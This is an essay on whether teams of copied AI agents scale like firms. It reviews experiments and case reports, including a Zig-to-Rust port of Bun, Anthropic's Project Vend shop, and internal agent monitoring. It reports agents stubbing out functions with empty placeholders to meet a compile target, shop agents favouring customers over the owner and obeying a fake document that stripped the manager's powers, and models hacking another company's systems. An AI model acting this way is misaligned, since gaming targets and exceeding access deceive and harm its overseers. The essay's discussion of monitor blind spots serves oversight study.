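Using a team changed performance by −0.3% on average, but the results differed greatly between tasks. Financial analysis divides easily, since one agent can read news about a merger while another reads company filings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the last. One agent could build a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting it. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the supplies, although a single agent could do both at once. Among firms, a chain of bakeries can divide its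 work as the financial analysts did, while designing an aircraft is more like the Minecraft tasks because each part of the work depends on the others.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to reduce performance when a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Better models might therefore gain less from teamwork on a given task, because they are more likely to succeed alone. The number of agents had no significant effect on its own, but the teams had at most four members. The statistical model behind these findings explained only about 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to, so it is a rough guide.

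In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked directly for the best number of agents by putting one to eight of them in a discussion. The agents all ran on the same model but were not exact copies, because each had its own personality and area of expertise. They spoke in turn for three rounds, and then the first agent gave the final answer. With larger models, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the group grew, but adding agents did not help smaller models.

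Every agent in these discussions read all the earlier messages. Two agents wrote six messages and read earlier ones 15 times in total, while eight agents wrote 24 messages and read earlier ones 276 times. The fall in accuracy might have come from the length of the text, since language models can handle long text poorly. To test this, Li and colleagues added meaningless filler to the shorter discussions so that all were the same length. In abstract algebra, one model's accuracy still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. Li and colleagues concluded that the agents' trouble coordinating caused the fall.

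The evidence for that conclusion is thin. They asked 17 questions per subject and repeated each test three times, so these percentages correspond to 31, 37 and 33 right answers out of 51. Teams of eight agents got four fewer answers right than teams of four. A real decline seems plausible, but we can't learn much from this test about how large it is or at what team size it begins.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of up to 32 copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2 build web applications, such as an online shop or a library catalogue. They found an "optimum" of about eight agents for most of the applications. The paper's title refers to the software engineer Fred Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

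However, this optimum is the number of agents at which each uses the fewest tokens (the small chunks of text that language models read and write), not the number that builds the best application or builds it most cheaply. Suppose four agents use 100,000 tokens each and eight agents use 80,000 each. The total then rises from 400,000 tokens to 640,000, even though each agent uses fewer. In the experiment, total use kept rising as the team grew, so a single agent would be cheapest if it could build an equally good application. The finding therefore doesn't show that teams of copies work best with eight members.

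### Copies that make the same mistakes

A team of copies may also do no better than one of its members, even if it coordinates well, because the copies may all make the same mistakes. Suppose 15 advisers each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. The majority will be right about 95% of the time if the advisers make their mistakes independently, but only 70% of the time if they all make the same mistakes, however well they communicate.

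Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much copies duplicate each other. The title refers to the French engineer Max Ringelmann, who found that people pulling together exert less force per person than people pulling alone. They define the effective size of a team of N agents as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how closely the agents' answers agree. It is 0 if they answer independently and 1 if they always give the same answer. When ρ is 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 independent ones and thirty are worth 1.9. Even a million would be worth no more than two.

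Bertalanič and Fortuna ran teams of up to 30 copies, mostly of small models that anyone can download. The copies answered a question separately, read each other's answers and then revised their own. A team's effective size, measured by the variety of its answers, levelled off at about 1.2 on hard multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on maths problems, so 30 copies gave hardly more variety than one or two.

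On one set of multiple-choice questions, copying alone produced nearly all of the agreement between the agents, with ρ at about 0.97 before they read each other's answers. On the maths problems, much of the agreement came from discussion, as ρ rose from 0.51 to 0.78 after the agents had read each other's answers.

Agreement is not a problem when the copies are right, so Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured whether the copies got the same questions right and wrong. By this measure, the benefit of adding copies levelled off in the maths test too, even when the copies didn't read each other's answers. Their wrong answers varied more, but they still tended to fail on the same problems.

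Discussion itself added little. Rereading only their own answers before revising them raised agents' accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. Accuracy differed from this by no more than about 3 points when agents read colleagues' answers instead. A company could therefore get most of the benefit of a discussion among copies by asking one copy to check its work.

Mistakes that all the copies share keep a team from gaining much by having more members check the same question, but they don't make it worse than a single agent, as poor coordination can. These mistakes would remain even if every copy were perfectly loyal, so they are not an agency problem. They would also remain if messages were instant and never misunderstood, so it is misleading to group them with coordination problems such as delays and clashing plans.

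In these tests, only mixing models lifted this limit. Bertalanič and Fortuna combined equal numbers of agents from three model families, whose mistakes differed more often. But in the imaginary company, o3 bargained over data that Claude Sonnet 4 shared freely, so a firm that mixed models to get better answers might bring back some of the conflict it had hoped to avoid.

### From a team to a firm

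Most of these experiments put more agents on one job, such as adding features to a program or answering a single question, but a firm usually grows by taking on more jobs. Thirty copies answering the same maths problem may do no better than two independent agents, while thirty copies answering different problems do thirty times as much work as one. A company could therefore employ a million agents even if every task were best done by a single agent. Shared mistakes would matter more if the company used one copy to audit another, or if the same error appeared in thousands of jobs at once.

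The imaginary company comes closer to a growing firm, because each new agent brought two more tasks at a time. But it had no managers, and every agent dealt directly with the others. The other teams had at most one coordinator or a few fixed management roles. These experiments therefore can't test for the garbled orders and stale information that limit size in the models of Williamson and Van Zandt.

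The experiments were also short. Weber and Camerer's merged teams of students got faster with practice, but the programming agents had no chance to learn a partner's habits over several projects. Yadav and colleagues ran a longer version of their experiment, with 30 rounds instead of 20. The o3 team rose from 17% of the ceiling to 25%, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro team from 79% to 83%, but the Claude Sonnet 4 team fell from 65% to 61%.

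The models are also old by the standards of the field. Li and colleagues used models from 2024, as did Bertalanič and Fortuna for most of their tests. Yadav and colleagues used models from 2025, as did Khatua and colleagues. The exact success rates are therefore a poor guide to what newer models can do. It is less clear that newer models would work better together. Among the eight models in the imaginary company, general ability had almost no relation to output, although eight is too few to rule out a connection.

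Even a large loss from teamwork would not necessarily keep a firm small because, as Dai argued, separate firms may coordinate just as badly. None of these experiments compared coordination inside a firm with coordination between firms. Researchers could test this by giving several groups of copies related jobs and letting them either trade with each other or work under a shared coordinator. If the groups under a shared coordinator did better than the trading groups when there were ten groups but worse when there were a thousand, that would be direct evidence of a limit on the size of a firm run by copies.

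## Large numbers of AI agents at work

Companies already use teams of copied agents for real work, and some of these teams are much larger than the ones in the experiments. Most accounts of this work come from the company that sells the model. Nobody ran a comparison group, and firms have little reason to publish their failures. The accounts can therefore show what these teams can do and what went wrong along the way, but not how often they succeed.

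### A lead agent and its searchers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that answers research questions. A lead agent plans the search and gives parts of it to subagents, which work at the same time and send back what they find. On Anthropic's own test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. One task was to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The single agent searched step by step and failed, while the team split up the work and found the answers.

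The team also used more computing. In Anthropic's data, a team typically uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about four). On a public test of web searching, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the 90.2% gain may come from extra computing. When Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents about the same amount of computing, the best teams did only 9% better on web searches. But a single agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a firm may have to divide the work among agents to use more computing on a question.

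The early versions coordinated badly. The lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent then looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Some lead agents started 50 subagents for a simple question. These were coordination costs rather than agency problems, because no agent gained from them. Anthropic reduced them by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, a format for the answer, advice on sources and clear limits on its task. Subagents can also save long results in a file and send only a reference to it, which avoids some of the garbling in Williamson's model.

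Waiting was harder to remove. The lead agent can't continue until every subagent in a round has finished, so one slow search can hold up the whole team. The lead agent also can't redirect subagents while they are working.

Research reports rarely have a single right answer, so Anthropic used a language model to grade them for accuracy, completeness and the quality of their sources. Human testers still found problems that the automated tests had missed, such as agents favoring low-quality websites over academic papers. Anthropic warned that agent teams were a poor fit for work with many interdependent parts, and that most coding is harder to divide than research.

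### A million lines in eleven days

Less than a year later, a much larger team of agents did well at one kind of coding. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used copies of Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code. Sumner chose Rust because its compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes.

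The port took 11 days. One engineer ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. At Anthropic's public prices, the computing would have cost about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, but nobody tested this. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that Anthropic had not yet released.

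The agents could translate the old program file by file without making many joint decisions, because its design already determined how the parts fitted together. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide for every agent. He then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to disrupt each other's work. They shared one copy of the files, and some used commands that set aside or discarded work other agents hadn't finished saving. A separate copy for each agent would have filled the disk. Sumner banned the commands and divided the agents into four groups of 16, with one copy per group. The machine still slowed the work, because one slow search could freeze the disk for minutes.

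After that, the agents needed to tell each other very little. When they had translated all the files, the compiler produced a list of about 16,000 errors, which the workflow sorted by section of the program and divided among them. Later, they worked from a list of failing tests. These agents could use the compiler and the tests to check whether their code worked with everyone else's, whereas the pairs of programmers in CooperBench had to rely on each other's descriptions.

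For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. He had noticed that agents, like people, tend to favour accepting code they wrote themselves. Copies of one model can evidently work towards opposing aims when their instructions differ. Sumner used this deliberately, much as the firm in Dessein and colleagues' model gives its managers different goals so that each does his own job well.

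One failure looked more like an agency problem. When Sumner asked the agents to make every section compile, some replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. An employee who did this would be meeting his target at the owner's expense, though an agent may have taken the request too literally. The agents also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

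Bun's tests made the project much easier to check. They were written in a third language, so they worked on the new version unchanged, and they made more than a million checks. The agents kept working until the new version passed on all six systems that Bun supports. Even so, the tests and the two reviewers missed 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. This fits the finding that copies share mistakes, but human reviewers might have missed the same faults.

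The new version is in use, and Willison (2026), a software blogger, found signs of the Rust code in his own copy of Anthropic's programming tool. But a blog post, *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*, quotes Sumner saying on the second day of the port that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". If he had thrown it out, he would probably not have published such a detailed account, and other teams may have abandoned similar projects without telling anyone. Sumner also didn't repeat the port with 16 or 256 agents, so we can't tell whether output per agent was rising or falling at 64.

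### A manager built on the same model

Agents can check each other's code against a compiler and tests, but a manager usually has to rely more on judgment. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and worked alone. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling things below cost.

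Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company moved Claudius to newer models and gave it a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. The manager set sales targets and decided on requests for discounts and other favours to customers. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items.

The manager may not have supervised as well as that suggests, because it approved about eight lenient requests for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of an item instead of part of it. The shop started to make money, but Anthropic suspects this may have happened despite the manager. Claudius also had a newer model, better tools and customers who were getting tired of asking for deals, so the accounts can't show what the manager contributed.

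The two agents also missed the same problems. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. On some nights the agents sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" instead of discussing the shop. Anthropic pointed out that they shared many weaknesses because they ran on the same underlying model.

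Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* also tested Claudius and its manager. According to a reporter's account in To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and the journalists staged a "boardroom coup" against the manager. Claudius passed on a fake document suspending the manager's powers, and the manager accepted it.

The firm in Calvo and Wellisz's model can keep growing by adding supervisors, but a supervisor with the same weaknesses as its subordinates adds cost and little control. The Bun reviewers ran on the same model as the writers and still caught many bugs, possibly because Sumner had told them to look for faults and because a reviewer of code has something definite to check. The shop's manager had to decide whether a customer deserved a refund, which no test could settle.

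Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to treat customers as a kind friend would. If so, the lost money was largely an agency cost. The two agents mostly agreed with each other but favoured the customers over the owner, so the shop had something close to value matching without owner alignment. The onion contract was different, because a perfectly loyal manager who didn't know the law could have made the same mistake.

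Procedures helped more than the manager did. Anthropic prompted Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering requests, which led to higher prices and more realistic promises. A third agent took over T-shirts and other branded goods, leaving Claudius to sell food and drinks, and this division of work also went well. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) recommends that engineers borrow such methods from human organisations more generally.

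Andon Labs has since set up larger businesses, in which a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. At its San Francisco store, an agent called Luna hired two people to do the physical work (Fortune, 2026). A business like this has to deal with ordinary staff problems as well as the weaknesses of its agents.

### When people can't check everything

The port added about a million lines to Bun. A person who could check 1,000 lines an hour would need about 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, to review them. Sumner read much of the code, but he put more effort into checking that the reviewers and tests were working. When something went wrong, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

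Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that human review had become a new bottleneck across the company. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company warns that this increase overstates the gain in productivity.

Suppose a change takes an engineer eight hours to write and two hours to review. If agents do all the writing, she can finish five times as many changes, however many agents the company runs. To go faster, she has to spend less time reviewing each change or let software do some of the reviewing. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. When the company tested it on old code, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that had caused past failures of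 its website. That is a useful improvement, but most of those bugs would still have got through.

Reviewing agents' work is partly a coordination cost and partly an agency cost. An agent that shared all the company's goals would still write bugs and misread requests, so somebody would need to check its work. But the company wouldn't have to check whether the agent had filled the program with placeholder code to meet a target.

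A reliable score can replace much of this checking because nobody has to judge every attempt, but somebody still has to decide whether the score measures the right thing. Anthropic describes a project in which several agents worked on how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one, proposing their own experiments and sharing their findings. The score measured how much of the stronger model's advantage remained under the weaker model's supervision. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours. But people had chosen the problem and designed the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

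By August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Many of them may have been doing unrelated jobs for different employees, so the figure doesn't show that 30,000 copies can work as one team. Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that it does most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. People were involved in every area the company measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such estimates and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks.

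People see very little of what these agents do. Software checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. A second system scans the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for more automated checks, after which about 50 reach a person. If people spent ten minutes on each of the 100,000, Anthropic would need more than 400 full-time reviewers. So few decisions may be blocked because the agents seldom do anything harmful, or because the software misses many harmful actions. Monitors that shared the agents' blind spots, as the shop's manager did, would miss more.

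A firm would need this monitoring even if its agents worked together perfectly, because they might still not do what its owners want. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training of its models after it found that the models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup.

Like the need for managers in Farach's model, the need for human review doesn't by itself limit a firm's size, as long as reviewers can judge each agent's work separately. Anthropic's second system also looks for problems that develop gradually across several agents. These are harder to divide among reviewers, because each agent's record may look harmless on its own. Among 30,000 agents there are about 450 million possible pairs. The agents in most pairs have nothing to do with each other, so software can ignore those pairs, but it has to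 identify the ones that matter.
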